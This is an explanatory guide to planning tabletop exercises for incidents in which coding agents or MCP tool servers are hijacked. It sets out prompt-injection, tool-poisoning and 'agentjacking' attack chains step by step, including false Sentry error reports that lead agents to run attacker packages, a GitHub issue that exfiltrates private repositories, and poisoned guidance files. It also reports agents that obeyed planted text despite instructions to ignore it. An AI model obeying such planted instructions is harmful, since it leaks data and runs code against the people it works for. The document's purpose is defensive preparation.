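# Tabletop exercises for compromised coding agents, malicious MCP servers and poisoned AI incident response

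## Background on tabletop exercises, coding agents and tool servers

In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through a fictional incident with a facilitator, using its real plans, people and tools, to find out where the plans fail. Organisations have long run these exercises on power failures, fires and computer break-ins. Incidents involving AI systems that can act inside a company's network are less familiar.

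A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent is a language model that reads and changes code, runs commands and calls tools with the developer's permissions. It opens the bug report and the related files. One file, which an outside contributor added a week earlier, contains an instruction for AI tools to copy customer records to an outside address before running the tests. The agent copies the records using a cloud key on the developer's machine that it legitimately uses for testing, then fixes the bug and reports success. Nobody stole a password, and the cloud provider's log shows a permitted use of a valid key.

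OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes a similar case in which the planted text contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test. The guide recommends letting the agent propose changes but never merge them, so that a bad change doesn't reach production. Responders in the cloud-key version don't have this protection, because the records are gone before anyone has a proposal to review.

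### What an exercise can find out

The usual definitions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Special Publication 800-84, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006). The guide describes a tabletop exercise as discussion only, with no equipment deployed. People with roles in a plan meet for two to eight hours, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions, and a data collector takes notes. The notes go into an after-action report, which records the findings and who will fix what by when.

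A tabletop exercise is good at exposing confusion about authority. In the bug-fix case, it would soon reveal whether the developer, the cloud team and the security team each assumed that another would revoke the key. The exercise cannot show that revoking the key works, or how long it takes, because nobody actually revokes it. A claim such as "We would just disable it" can go unchallenged unless the facilitator asks to see the procedure.

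In a functional exercise, people perform their actual duties for anything from several hours to several days. Grance and colleagues specify a simulated operational environment, though many people assume the work is done on live systems. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, classes functional exercises as "operations-based", a category in which participants actually start communications or mobilise staff, and which can reveal gaps in resources. For example, the exercise might show that the engineer on call lacks permission to revoke the key, or needs forty minutes to find the right log. Its findings apply to the real network only as far as the simulation resembles it. NIST uses a separate term, "test", for measuring whether a system component works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation, such as revoking a key and timing how long the agent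 keeps its access.

In a red-team exercise, testers attack an organisation's real defences with its permission. This can show whether a planted instruction gets through and whether anyone notices, but it reveals much less about the decisions that follow. Testers normally stop before doing real harm, so nobody has to telephone a regulator or take a product offline, and if the defences block the first step, the rest of the response plan isn't tested. Organisations use the names for types of exercise differently, and Grance and colleagues decline to call their own definitions definitive, so it helps to agree beforehand which type is meant.

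### The loop inside a coding agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A harness, the software layer around the model, connects it to instructions, tools and a place to run commands. The bug fix then proceeds as a loop:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it decides what to do. At the start this includes standing instructions, the developer's request, guidance files from the project and descriptions of the available tools.
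2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as open a file or run the tests.
3. The harness compares the call with its permission rules, asks the developer for approval if the rules require it, and carries out the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, whether that is the contents of a file, an error message or a web page.
5. The model receives the longer context and chooses again.

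Fixing even a small bug can take dozens of rounds. Earlier results generally stay in the context, so a sentence the agent read in the third round can still affect what it does in the thirtieth.

The model does not access the cloud account directly. It writes a request, and an ordinary program carries it out with that program's own permissions. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping credentials outside the context, a common precaution that stops the model from pasting a key into a message. But the model can still use the key by requesting a command that reads it from the developer's settings. The harness does not necessarily confine the agent either. According to the guide, isolation depends on the surrounding environment and its controls.

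### Why planted text can steer an agent

Older kinds of software can keep data and instructions apart. A well-written program sends a database the query and the user's input separately, and the database never executes the input. A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the markers that separate the developer's request from the contents of a file are tokens in that same sequence. Training teaches models to give some marked parts more weight than others, which helps, but nothing in the model enforces this learned tendency as a rule.

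The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent's resulting failure to keep instructions separate from content "instruction boundary collapse".

A coding agent has to follow some of what it reads, since the bug report describes the behaviour to change and the contributors' guide lists the tests to run. It couldn't do its job if it were forbidden to obey anything in a file. The model must therefore judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write one that seems to belong.

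Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as a ticket, web page or log line. The victim's own request leads the agent to the text, so the attacker never has to address the agent in conversation. In jailbreaking, which Xu and colleagues trace to the same failure, the user is the one trying to get round the model's rules.

Context poisoning, the broader term, means placing false or hostile material where an AI system will read it and rely on it, whether or not the material contains an instruction. For example, a note in a company's asset list might wrongly describe an attacker's machine as an approved security scanner. A filter that searches for commands would miss the note because it contains none, but an AI system that relies on it may dismiss every alert about that machine. OpenAI's guide uses "context and memory poisoning" more narrowly,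 for harmful influence that persists across tasks or users. The broader sense is more useful for planning an exercise because a single false record can cause harm within one task.

Because no prompt wording fully solves the problem, the guide's main defences are outside the model, in repository rules, narrow permissions and limits on where data can go. Participants in an exercise can examine what happens when one of these defences is missing.

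### Tool servers and whose credentials they use

Many of an agent's tools come from separate programs, often connected through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer tools or data to an agent. One server might search a company's tickets, and another might query a database.

The application that runs the agent acts as the host and creates a separate client for each server. The server provides a list of its tools, with a plain-language description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The host puts these descriptions in the model's context so that the model can choose among the tools. When the model makes a tool call, the client passes it to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result that the host adds to the context. Whoever controls the server therefore controls text that the model reads in both the descriptions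 and the results, and hiding instructions in either is called tool poisoning.

Servers can be local processes or remote services, and this determines whose permissions an attacker could use. MCPowered, an explanatory site about the protocol, notes that the underlying message format has no access control. Local servers that exchange messages directly with the client on the same machine rely on the permissions of the operating-system user. Unless someone has restricted it, such a server can open anything the developer can, including files unrelated to its stated purpose. A remote server typically relies on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access with a token, without sharing a password. The server may then use a separate credential of its own to reach the database or ticket system behind it.

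A responder who finds a suspicious action in a log may see the developer's name or a machine identity, which is an account, key or token used by software rather than a person. Neither entry shows whether a person asked for the action.

Under the protocol's design, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the host enforces these boundaries. But the host also gathers material from all its clients for the model, so a hostile server that cannot contact a database server directly may still return text that leads the model to call the database server.

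### The security operations centre and the stages of response

A security operations centre is the team, in-house or on contract, that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and starts the response. Its main tool is a log-collection system, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) product. The system gathers telemetry (the logs, measurements and traces that systems record about their own activity) from laptops, servers, cloud accounts and applications. It converts the records to a common format and raises an alert when they match a rule, for instance when a key normally used to read test data is used to read customer records. An analyst then looks up related activity and either closes the alert or passes it on.

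In the bug-fix case, the log-collection system would probably have the cloud provider's record of the copying. The planted paragraph that caused the copying would be in the code repository and perhaps in the harness's record of the session, which the system may not collect.

Some AI responders now sort incoming alerts or summarise evidence for an analyst. Others recommend steps such as disconnecting a laptop, or carry them out themselves. An analyst can check a bad summary against the records, but a bad automatic action may cut off a healthy system before anyone looks. OpenAI's guide recommends limiting automatic response to well-bounded containment actions that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgment. AI responders also share the weakness of coding agents, because attackers can choose the user names, file names and web requests that end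 up in logs.

The main reference for the stages of a response is the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It organises incident response around six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. The right-hand column below applies each function to the invented case.

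| Function | What it covers | In the bug-fix case |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy and authority | A policy names who may shut down an agent |
| Identify | Knowledge of assets and risks | An inventory lists each agent and the keys it can use |
| Protect | Safeguards | The test key cannot open customer records |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | An analyst investigates the unusual copying |
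| Respond | Action on a detected incident | The team stops the agent and revokes the key |
| Recover | Restoring assets and operations | Developers get clean code and new keys |

The 2012 revision had a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Older plans may well still use those names. Nelson and colleagues dropped the cycle because incidents have become frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before applying the lessons, so improvement now runs alongside every function.

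They define an incident partly by the absence of lawful authority, so the bug-fix case counts as one even though the key was valid. They also no longer give detailed instructions for handling incidents, on the grounds that methods change too quickly and vary too much for one static publication. The detail has to come from each organisation's own procedures, which a tabletop exercise examines. The people involved include leaders who may have to approve shutting down a critical service, incident handlers, software developers, lawyers, press officers, the owners of the affected systems and outside contractors.

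### How many organisations this concerns

Coding agents have quickly become common. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site. Some 59% used AI agents at work, for coding or other tasks, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Sixty per cent blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems, so as many as two in five lacked that check.

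These respondents are unlikely to represent all developers. People volunteer for Stack Overflow's annual survey, which the company promotes mainly through its own channels, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The smaller April survey probably has the same problem.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and changes that list an agent as author. They found traces in an estimated 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects begun after late August 2025, compared with 26% to 33% of older ones. Many of the new projects are themselves AI tools, which skews the sample, and the traces can't be used to determine how much access an agent had.

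Vendors' figures are higher. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from JetBrains, which sells coding tools, puts weekly use at 90% of professional developers between May and July. In Stack Overflow's survey, 51% of full-stack developers used agents daily or weekly. A few months' growth and different samples may explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Even at the lower figure, an organisation with a software team should expect to find agents in use.

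None of these counts covers AI responders. The surveys concern developers and general office work, and public code doesn't show which tools are used inside a security operations centre. It is uncertain how widely security teams rely on AI responders and how many of those systems can act without approval, so a facilitator has to check both at the organisation running the exercise before writing a scenario.

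## How a scenario and its injects are designed

Planners who follow FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the general US method for planning exercises, first settle the purpose, the scope, the objectives and how they will judge the result. They then write a scenario that gives players a chance to meet the objectives. Designers tend to start with the attack instead, because it is the most interesting part of a scenario to write.

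*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 exercises run on a web platform for 743 people, mostly university students. Exercises designed from intuition tended to cover topics the designer found interesting and miss the gaps the players actually had. The evidence comes from questionnaires and instructors' discussions, with no comparison group, but the mistake is easy to make in exercises about AI, where a designer can spend days on an ingenious prompt injection that gives the players no decision to make.

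For a compromised agent scenario, designers first choose which parts of the response plan to test. They then write down what really happened in the scenario and work out what each team could see and when. Finally, they write the injects, which are the pieces of new information that players receive at set moments, and mark the decision each inject should force.

### Choosing what to test and writing the truth

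FEMA wants objectives to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff issue a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, following a named annex of the emergency plan. In the bug-fix case, where a coding agent copied customer records with a valid cloud key, a comparable objective would be for players to name, within 15 minutes of the first alert, the person who will revoke the key and to point to the line in the plan that gives that person the authority. The time limit covers only the decision because players don't actually revoke the key in a tabletop.

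*AI Incident Response Guidebook*, by Brennen (2026) of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, lists nine topics that an AI incident policy should cover. They include who makes decisions during an incident, how staff reproduce and verify a reported failure, when to watch a misbehaving system instead of cutting it off, and how to keep a reliable record of who has handled the evidence. Two or three of the nine are enough for one session. If the plan doesn't cover a topic at all, writing the missing page first takes less work than holding an exercise to discover that it is missing.

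The designer then writes the facilitator's truth, the record of what happened in the fictional incident. FEMA's nearest equivalent is "ground truth", the details that must stay consistent throughout. FEMA lists it as a document for all participants. That suits a flood exercise better than an investigation, so players should not see the record here because they have to work out what happened.

The truth behind the scenario also needs to cover what did not happen. Players constantly ask questions such as whether the records reached the outside address, whether the agent opened anything else with the same key, and how long the company keeps the session record. A facilitator who makes up the answers during the exercise will sooner or later contradict an earlier one.

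### What each team could see

With the truth written, the designer goes through it line by line and asks who would have known. For the bug-fix case, the result might look like this:

| Time | What happened | Who could see it | What remains hidden from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | An outside contributor adds a file with a planted instruction | Whoever reviewed the file | That an agent will follow the instruction |
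| 10:04 | The agent reads the file | Anyone who opens the session record | Nothing, but nobody has a reason to look yet |
| 10:05 | The agent copies customer records | The cloud team, in the access log | Why the agent used the key |
| 10:12 | The agent reports the bug fixed | The developer | The copying |
| 10:40 | An alert reaches the security team | The analyst on duty | Whether a person or an agent made the request |

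The third column has to match what the real company would have, because players will learn little about their company from a perfect transcript it would never have kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that help to explain an agent's behaviour: the prompts, the outside material it read, logs from the software around the model, any reasoning the model wrote out, its actions, and the state of its tools before and after. The company using an agent may hold only some of these, because the developer has the rest, and some records expire. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

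Missing evidence can make a good inject. *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026) is one of several scenarios from Synergetic Solutions, a firm that facilitates tabletop exercises. In it, someone has altered a website tool so that it fetches whole pages from addresses it should not reach. The log shows two successful fetches from the address that serves a client's member directory, but the tool never recorded what came back. The client's director wants a yes or no before a board meeting the next morning, and the players have to write a reply that admits they don't know.

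### Writing injects that force a decision

FEMA's master scenario events list is a useful template, although FEMA reserves it for exercises in which people actually carry out their duties. Each entry has ten fields: number, scenario time, event type, means of delivery, sender, recipient, message, expected response, objective, and notes. For the 10:40 alert, the recipient is the analyst, the message is that someone used a test key to read customer records, and the expected response is to find the key's owner and decide whether to revoke the key.

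The designer should fill in the expected response first. If they can't name one, the inject only gives players information, and it can probably be cut unless a later decision depends on it. Each option should also have a drawback, which rules out questions like "Do you investigate?" that have only one answer. A better decision is whether to revoke the key at once, which will stop the evening's software release, or wait twenty minutes to copy the session record, which leaves the attacker's route open. Reasonable people will disagree about which is worse.

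Sometimes the players don't do what the designer expected. Vykopal and colleagues say that planning for this is the hardest shift in thinking for designers, who naturally plan a story and forget to ask what follows if players skip a step. On their platform, player actions trigger later injects, and some exercises stalled because a team missed an action the designer had thought obvious. A human facilitator can improvise a way out, but FEMA's remedy of writing a contingency inject in advance is better. For example, if by 11:00 nobody has asked who owns the key, the cloud team's manager phones to ask why it is still active.

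### What changes when the attacker acts through an agent

Conventional exercises often open with malware or a login from an unexpected country. An agent using its owner's key produces neither, so the exercise has to open with a permitted action that looks wrong to someone who knows the business. Participants will then disagree when asked "Was this authorised?", because the key allowed the action but no person requested it.

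The engineers will want to repeat the request to see whether the agent misbehaves again. It may not, because models usually pick their words partly at random, and the files, tool results or model version may have changed since. If a planted instruction works three times in ten, the agent will behave normally in all of three retries about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). A designer can give the players one retry in which the agent behaves normally and watch whether anybody declares the matter closed. Ezell and colleagues list what a proper reconstruction needs, including the exact model and system version, the settings that control randomness and the same runtime environment. The facilitator's truth should record which of these the company kept.

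Agents also act faster than people can meet to discuss a response. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a customer-support agent makes 214 changes in 75 minutes and finishes more than four hours before anyone notices. At that rate, it would make nearly thirty more changes during a ten-minute discussion. The designer can have the attack finish before play begins, so that the exercise focuses on discovery and repair. Or the attack can continue during play while the facilitator announces the rising number of changes, which soon shows whether anyone has the authority to stop the agent without calling a meeting.

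Finally, the players can't tell at first what kind of incident they have. An outsider's text may have hijacked the agent, the agent may simply be faulty, or someone may have stolen its key and used it directly. A hijacked agent's session record should contain the text that steered it, while a faulty agent's record shows the wrong action with no such text before it. If a thief used the key, the receiving system will have logged requests that don't appear in the agent's own log. The designer has to decide which record the players get first, because it will shape their first theory.

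### "The Credential That Should Have Expired"

Synergetic Solutions published this scenario on 30 November 2026, and its main subject is the ambiguity. Ferncliff Bookings, a fictional company of 35 people, sells reservation software to hotels and hostels. Its agent, Harbor, reads support tickets, looks up customer data, drafts replies and makes a few routine changes itself. Harbor's credential was issued when it was a prototype and lets it read and change every customer's records. Company policy requires such credentials to expire after ninety days, but nobody put Harbor's on the list.

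At 08:15 on a Wednesday, a hotel reports that six reservations changed overnight. It hasn't opened a ticket in three weeks. Seven injects follow:

| Minutes in | What the players learn | Theory it favours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Harbor changed records at 19 customers, all under one ticket from a twentieth | Hijacked agent | Whether to stop Harbor |
| 20 | The internal interface returns every customer's data if a request omits the customer's ID | Faulty software | Whether to call it a bug |
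| 30 | Four more hotels complain, two with guests arriving that day | None | Who tells the hotels, and what |
| 45 | The model's provider announced an update the evening before | Faulty model | Whether to blame the vendor in a customer note |
| 60 | Harbor's credential exported all guest records at 01:10, from an unfamiliar address | Stolen key | Whether to correct what the hotels heard |
| 75 | A second credential has the same name, and a departed contractor's account created it | Stolen key or insider | Which to revoke, and what to save first |
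| 90 | The chief executive asks whether the guest records have left the company | None | Whether to call it a data breach |

The injects are cleverly ordered. The first is a ticket requesting that Harbor extend a hold for "the other properties in my group", which could be an attack or a customer's loose wording. The team then considers each theory in turn, and the model update is a tempting explanation because it would put the blame on someone else. The team misses the export for an hour because it has been reading Harbor's action log, and Harbor never made the export request.

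The later discoveries also concern events from before 08:15, so the facilitator can reveal the export without contradiction whatever the players decide about Harbor at minute 10. The drawback is that the players' decisions have few consequences. For example, the script includes no penalty for leaving the second credential active.

A facilitator has to fill some gaps before using the scenario. The injects don't establish whether the same person wrote the ticket and ran the export, why a flaw that exposed every customer's data led to changes at only nineteen customers, or which of the two identically named credentials was used for the 01:10 request. The last gap matters for the lesson because the second credential was eleven days old, so a ninety-day expiry rule would not have blocked it.

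Some injects also make the players' moves for them. At minute 60, an inject has the head of engineering ask for the interface's access log. A player has that role, and whether they think to ask is one of the most useful things the exercise could show. It would be better to provide the log when a player requests it and keep the scripted request as a contingency inject.

Three of the six players come from engineering: the department's head, Harbor's owner and a backend developer. The others are the chief executive and the heads of support and product. There is no lawyer or security lead, which is realistic for a company of 35, but the team is still scored on whether it called legal when it first suspected unauthorised access. A larger organisation should include both roles.

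### Two shorter formats

In-Q-Tel's role-play is about an AI tool that fails without being attacked. Players form the AI incident response team of a US intelligence agency whose analysts have used a fictional program, FakeFinder, to judge whether a video is a deepfake. An incident report alleges that the program performs badly, and later injects raise the stakes. Brennen gives the length as 60 minutes. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a session at the US National Defense University in September 2023 that lasted over 90 minutes.

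Each player receives one of seven roles, from data scientist to deputy director, and each role has its own interests. The officer playing the senior analyst set out to present the problem as "a tool failure and not an intelligence failure", which put her at odds with the data scientist. She also tried to buy time for human analysts to check the video, until the players received an inject about an imminent invasion of Taiwan. The group went ahead with the intelligence and was wrong, and the President's senior adviser rebuked them.

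Arguments over blame are also likely in a real agent incident, and assigning roles is a good way to bring them out. But the players responded for an invented agency, so the session could not reveal gaps in their own organisation's plan. Synergetic Solutions also uses an invented company, but tells players to respond using their current people, tools and plans, with their own response plan open in front of them.

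The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide, is for groups of three to five, including a facilitator who needs no expertise. It splits an hour into ten minutes for briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for injects and ten for agreeing on actions. Its three scenarios, none of which involves an attacker, are a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with inaccurate AI-written citations.

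The guide tells facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works and back to governance. That suits its scenarios, but in a hijacking the decision depends on technical details. For example, stopping the agent doesn't prevent a thief who has its key from using it. The guide's follow-up questions are useful in any exercise. When someone says "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded.

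An hour is probably enough for executives to practise one or two decisions. A team that has to compare logs and change its mind needs longer, as the 90 minutes of injects in the Ferncliff scenario suggest.

### Turning a red-team attack into injects

Players can't easily dismiss a premise based on measured results. In-Q-Tel built its role-play on its own 2021 tests of the top models from a public deepfake-detection competition. One model was six times more likely to flag a real video as fake if it showed an East Asian face than if it showed a White one.

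A company can do the same with its own agent:

1. Testers build an isolated copy of the code repository, the agent and its tools, filled with invented data.
2. They replace every credential with a decoy, a key that opens nothing real and raises an alert when someone uses it.
3. They plant the hostile text, give the agent an ordinary request and repeat the run, counting how often the attack works.
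4. They save the agent's transcript, its tool calls and the logs from every connected system, along with the times, model version and settings.
5. The designer cuts these records into injects, giving each team only what it could have seen.

The recordings supply details that an author would struggle to invent, such as the agent's cheerful summary of the bug it has fixed, or the four hundred routine log lines around the one that matters. Testers may also find that a log the designer was counting on doesn't exist. If the attack fails in every run, the designer should choose another entry point or note in the scenario's ground truth that this step is invented. Even a successful recording shows only how one model version behaved on one day, and a later version may behave differently.

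The rehearsal needs strict rules, since agents can do damage without an attacker. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system until the computer was unusable.

- The owner of the systems approves the rehearsal in writing, and a named person watches it with the means to stop it.
- The copy has no route to production systems or the internet, apart from the connection to the model's provider if the model runs elsewhere. A machine inside the copy stands in for the attacker's server.
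- Real credentials and customer data stay out, including keys left behind in command histories and browser sessions.
- Testers delete the copy afterwards, with any memory the agent has stored, and restrict access to the recordings.
- Players receive a description of the planted instruction and never its working text. Someone may paste an inject into an AI assistant, which could follow it.
- Every handout carries a label marking it as exercise material, as FEMA advises, and stays out of the ticket queues and logs that live agents read.

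### Who must be in the room

CoSN's *Facilitating a Tabletop Incident Response Exercise* (2025), from a US association for school technology staff, calls the choice of participants the facilitator's first task. It is easier once the decisions are on paper, because each one needs somebody present who could really take it. For a compromised agent, that means at least:

- the incident lead named in the plan, and the alternate;
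- the engineer who owns the agent and knows what it connects to;
- someone able to revoke its access, who may work in a different team from its owner;
- a security analyst who can read the agent's records alongside the cloud and application logs;
- the owner of the affected data or service;
- a lawyer or privacy officer;
- whoever speaks to customers;
- an executive who can accept the cost of an outage.

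The alternate matters because plans tend to assume that everyone can be reached. In *The Edits Nobody Approved*, the plan names a contractor to decide whether to shut down a shared feature, but the contractor is unavailable and the founder is in a sales meeting with her phone off. Any outside company that runs the agent or holds its logs should attend too. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* brought together AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

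Nine people is more than some guides recommend. Vykopal and colleagues found that teams of three worked best and that some members of larger groups disengaged, though the participants were mostly students. Splitting the players into two or three groups helps. It also allows the developers to receive the agent's success message while the security team gets the alert, so the facilitator can see how long they take to share what they know.

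FEMA prefers that planners not play in the exercise and instead serve as "trusted agents" who know the scenario and don't disclose it. The engineer who owns the AI agent is an obvious choice both to help write the scenario and to play in it. Where possible, another engineer should check the technical details so that the owner can play without knowing the scenario in advance.

### When the script decides the outcome

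The usual complaint about scripted scenarios, that the author's assumptions decide how they end, is often fair. In *The Edits Nobody Approved*, the facilitator asks at minute 20 whether to ship a block on suspicious traffic, and at minute 45 announces that the block has shipped, even if the team decided to wait. Similarly, the rebuke at the end of In-Q-Tel's exercise is weak evidence that the players chose badly, because the people who wrote the scenario also wrote the consequences.

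A fixed script lets an organisation compare teams, because they all face the same conditions, and lets a small business without an exercise designer use a published exercise unchanged. The National AI Centre tells facilitators to use its injects as written. When an exercise tests a particular company's plan, however, the players' choices should affect what happens next.

Branching injects are one remedy, but full branching soon becomes unmanageable, since five yes-or-no decisions produce 32 possible endings. Vykopal and colleagues found that a structure that looked elegant on a whiteboard could be too much for instructors to manage. It is more practical to keep the facts of the incident fixed, vary only the consequences of the players' decisions and bring the branches back together. In the Ferncliff scenario, a second export could follow at minute 80 if the contractor's credential is still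 active. If the players have revoked it without saving its records, they avoid the export but can no longer tell who used it.

Dice can also decide whether an action succeeds. In *Rolls & Responders*, a toolkit from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ), players roll a twenty-sided die. Examining log files needs a 5 or higher, an 80% chance, and using an unfamiliar tool needs a 10 or higher, a 55% chance. A responder who has worked late may have to roll twice and keep the lower number, which cuts that 55% to about 30%. The group discusses the difficulty, and the facilitator has the final word. Dice are a fair way to decide whether a tired analyst finds the right log line within the hour, but they shouldn't decide whether the company keeps the log at all, because somebody can look that up.

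Rehearsed evidence limits the author differently, because the agent's actions come from a recording. The author still chooses the attack and which parts of the recording to show, so someone else should review the draft. Vykopal and colleagues recommend having a second designer challenge the first one's ideas. They also found generative AI useful for spotting gaps in the trigger conditions, but not for judging an exercise's difficulty or purpose.

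An independent reviewer should read the injects before reading what actually happened in the scenario, write down what they seem to show, and look for sensible actions that the script doesn't cover. A reviewer from the same company may share colleagues' mistaken beliefs, especially about which records exist, so they should ask to see a real sample of every log that appears in the scenario.

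## The compromised coding agent

In the bug-fix case, the hostile instruction was in a file in the company's repository. Attackers can also leave text in an outside service the agent reads, such as an error tracker, or tamper with the agent's software. These routes differ in how many people they affect. A false error report affects whoever asks an agent to look at that error. An instruction file can affect everyone who opens the project with an agent, and a tampered update can affect everyone who installs it, whatever they are working on.

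Responders can't tell whether closing a session has ended the attack until they know how the attacker compromised the agent, and they probably won't know that in the first hour.

### Hostile text from an honest source

Issue trackers and error trackers are designed to collect text from strangers, so that text can reach an agent through a company's trusted connection without anyone breaking in.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem using GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work in any repository its user can open. The attacker files an issue in a public repository, and the owner later asks an agent to look through the open issues. The planted issue leads the agent to copy material from the owner's private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one, where the attacker can read it. Willison quotes the issue in *GitHub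 MCP Exploited*. In a friendly tone, the attacker complains that the project's author deserves more recognition and asks for a new chapter based on the author's other repositories.

Willison calls the conditions for this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send information out. The attack fails if any one is missing, so a designer should check that the company's agent has all three before building a scenario around the attack.

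DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers consider the weakness architectural, not a bug in GitHub's server. Developers could avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow". In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys (GitHub, 2025). This should catch an access key in a public pull request, but a paragraph about an unannounced product would probably get through because it contains no key.

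The attack that Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, calls "agentjacking" goes further, because the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how the attack works with Sentry, a widely used service that collects error reports from applications. Websites send these reports from their visitors' browsers, so each page must contain the key for submitting them, called a Data Source Name (DSN). The key can only submit reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish.

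1. The attacker copies the DSN from the source code of a company's website.
2. The attacker submits a false error. Its message includes a section headed "Resolution" that contains a command, formatted to match Sentry's own advice.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry errors.
4. The agent fetches the errors through Sentry's MCP server, and the false one enters its context with the rest.
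5. The agent runs the command, which downloads a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript software, and executes it with the developer's permissions.

Sentry's server only returned text. The damage came from the agent's ability to run commands, so a team that reviews the server and the agent's command access separately could easily approve both.

Tenet searched public sources for DSNs and found 2,388 organisations whose keys accepted injected reports. It then planted errors that pointed to its own package. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* reports that the package looked for secrets in the machine's settings, checked the sizes of cloud configuration files and sent Tenet a summary labelled as a security scan. Tenet calls the testing controlled, which fairly describes the package, but the targets were real companies. They included one worth about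 $250 billion and a cloud-security vendor, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The agents were Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked on Windows, macOS and automated cloud pipelines.

Tenet put the success rate at 85%, which presumably means that agents usually obeyed the false error once they had read it. It can't be the share of exposed organisations that an attacker could hijack, since 85% of 2,388 would be about 2,030 and Tenet recorded just over 100 cases of agents running its package. The number of attempts is also unclear, because Hackread describes more than 100 organisations where an agent ran the code, whereas The Hacker News (2026) describes tests against more than 100 organisations, 85% of them successful. A designer can safely treat the attack as likely to work on an agent with the same access and settings,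 but should measure the rate on the company's own agent before putting a number in a scenario.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that agents ran the package even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data. This result is useful for exercises because a player will eventually say that the company's standing instructions already forbid agents from acting on untrusted data. The facilitator can accept that the instructions exist and still rule that the agent ran the command.

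Tenet, which sells protection for agents, overstates its case when it also argues that security tools have nothing to detect because every action in the chain is authorised. A laptop that downloads an unfamiliar package and then contacts a server it has never used before leaves traces, and many companies monitor for both. A rule requiring approval for new packages would also have given the developer a chance to refuse. Tenet's argument is stronger against tools that look only for stolen passwords or known malware.

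Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and suggested that model makers were better placed to act. It added a filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's test. The press coverage includes no reply from Anthropic, Cursor or OpenAI. Sentry's position is reasonable, since an error tracker that rejected any report containing advice or code would be little use to programmers. But its refusal leaves customers to decide what an agent may do after reading an error, and a response plan should name who makes that decision.

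Tenet followed up in August with attacks on several services. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the Sentry version, in which a false report first reached Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer adopted the planted fix as its own recommendation and passed it to a coding agent, which ran the attacker's code. An investigator who opens the coding agent's record would find a recommendation from a trusted source, and would have to go back another step to find the attacker's text. This makes the attack a good second inject for a team that stops investigating too early.

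### Hostile instruction and skill files

At the start of a session, a coding agent loads guidance files from the repository. These contain instructions on how to run the tests, which style to follow and what to leave alone. Skill files contain instructions for a particular task, such as preparing a release, and the agent loads them when the task comes up. The agent is meant to follow both kinds of file, which makes them more attractive to an attacker than an ordinary source file.

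An attacker might submit a pull request that fixes a real bug and also adds two sentences to one of these guidance files, perhaps with instructions to use the attacker's package whenever the agent needs to handle dates. The reviewer reads the code carefully but skims the guidance because it looks like documentation. After the merge, every developer who updates their copy of the project gets the new file. Nothing happens for two weeks, until somebody asks for a calendar feature and the agent adds the attacker's package.

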